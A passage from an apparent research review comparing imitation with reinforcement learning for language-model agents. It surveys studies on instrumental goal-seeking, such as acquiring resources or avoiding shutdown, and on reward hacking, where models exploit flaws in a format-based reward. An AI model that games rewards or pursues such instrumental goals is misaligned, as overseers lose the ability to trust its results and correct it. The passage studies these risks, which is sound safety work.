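The dependent searches resemble research most. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director. Among the questions of this kind that only one model solved, the rewarded model solved nine and the imitator solved one. Zhai and colleagues attribute the rewarded model's advantage to its exploring for itself. The rewards mainly improved how it used what it found, and had less effect on what it searched for.

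The differences amount to a few questions, and the imitator still outperformed the original model overall. It also learned from traces constructed after the fact, much like the reconstructed reasoning from which small models learned little. A model trained to imitate people who actually searched, made mistakes and recovered might do better.

Other papers support a middle position. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable effect on reasoning early in reinforcement learning but clearly helped by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewards teach models to combine smaller steps they could already perform into solutions they couldn't reach before. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus that rewards make models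 more reliable at what they can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks slightly too hard for them.

Reliability alone matters a great deal for long projects. Suppose a project requires ten steps in a row to succeed, and each step is as likely to succeed as the model's first answer was to be correct in Yue and colleagues' training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model would complete the project about once in 680,000 attempts, and afterwards about once in 5,200. An imitator can probably start with much better odds per step, but those odds would still multiply across steps in the same way.

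Developers could also select among an imitator's attempts without changing its weights. If they pick one of *n* attempts, no behaviour can become more than *n* times as likely as it was in a single attempt. Repeated rounds of training on the selected attempts have no such limit. The limit offers less protection against common shortcuts, since a randomly chosen passing attempt in the earlier example uses the shortcut 32% of the time. Making 256 attempts at a mathematics problem takes few resources, but few laboratories could run a long experiment 256 times. The need for outcome training is therefore likely to be greatest where each attempt takes the most resources, and such projects also provide the fewest results to train on.

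### Direct comparisons of goal-seeking

Few experiments compare how strongly models pursue instrumental goals after different kinds of training. He and colleagues (2025) created the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which Alparslan and colleagues later used, and reported more instrumental reasoning in models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained on human preferences. But the models also differed in size, developer and data. Preference training usually involves reinforcement learning too, with a reward based on people's judgments, so neither group consisted of imitators.

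Alparslan and colleagues removed many of these differences by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its rate of instrumental reasoning rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Direct preference optimisation, an intermediate stage in which the model learns to prefer the better of two answers, raised the rate from 25% to 38%. This was more than half of the rise, and it came before reinforcement learning with automatic checks began. Of the 76 scenarios, 13 produced instrumental reasoning only in the supervised fine-tuned version and three only in the final one. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 36% after supervised fine-tuning to 22% at the end of training.

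This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, but it has limits. The stages always come in the same order, so the effect of the rewards may depend on the training before them. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which could hide the plans of a model that learned to reason at greater length. The rewards were for individual answers, so acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown wouldn't have helped the model earn them. The supervised version is also a poor substitute for a model trained to imitate scientists, since supervised stages often use traces from other models.

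The evidence against rewards is clearer for one part of agency, the strength of search. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on questions about images. When the reward depended only on an answer's format, a small model's reward on chart questions rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Among the answers that earned more reward than the supervised model's, an especially large share exploited a flaw in the reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the supervised model was never trained on the flawed reward, but the main advantage claimed for copying is that it gives a model no reason to look for such flaws.

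None of these comparisons holds research skill fixed or includes a model that copied human researchers. Zhai and colleagues came closest to a suitable design by starting both models from the same weights and training them on the same problems, but they measured only whether the answers were correct.
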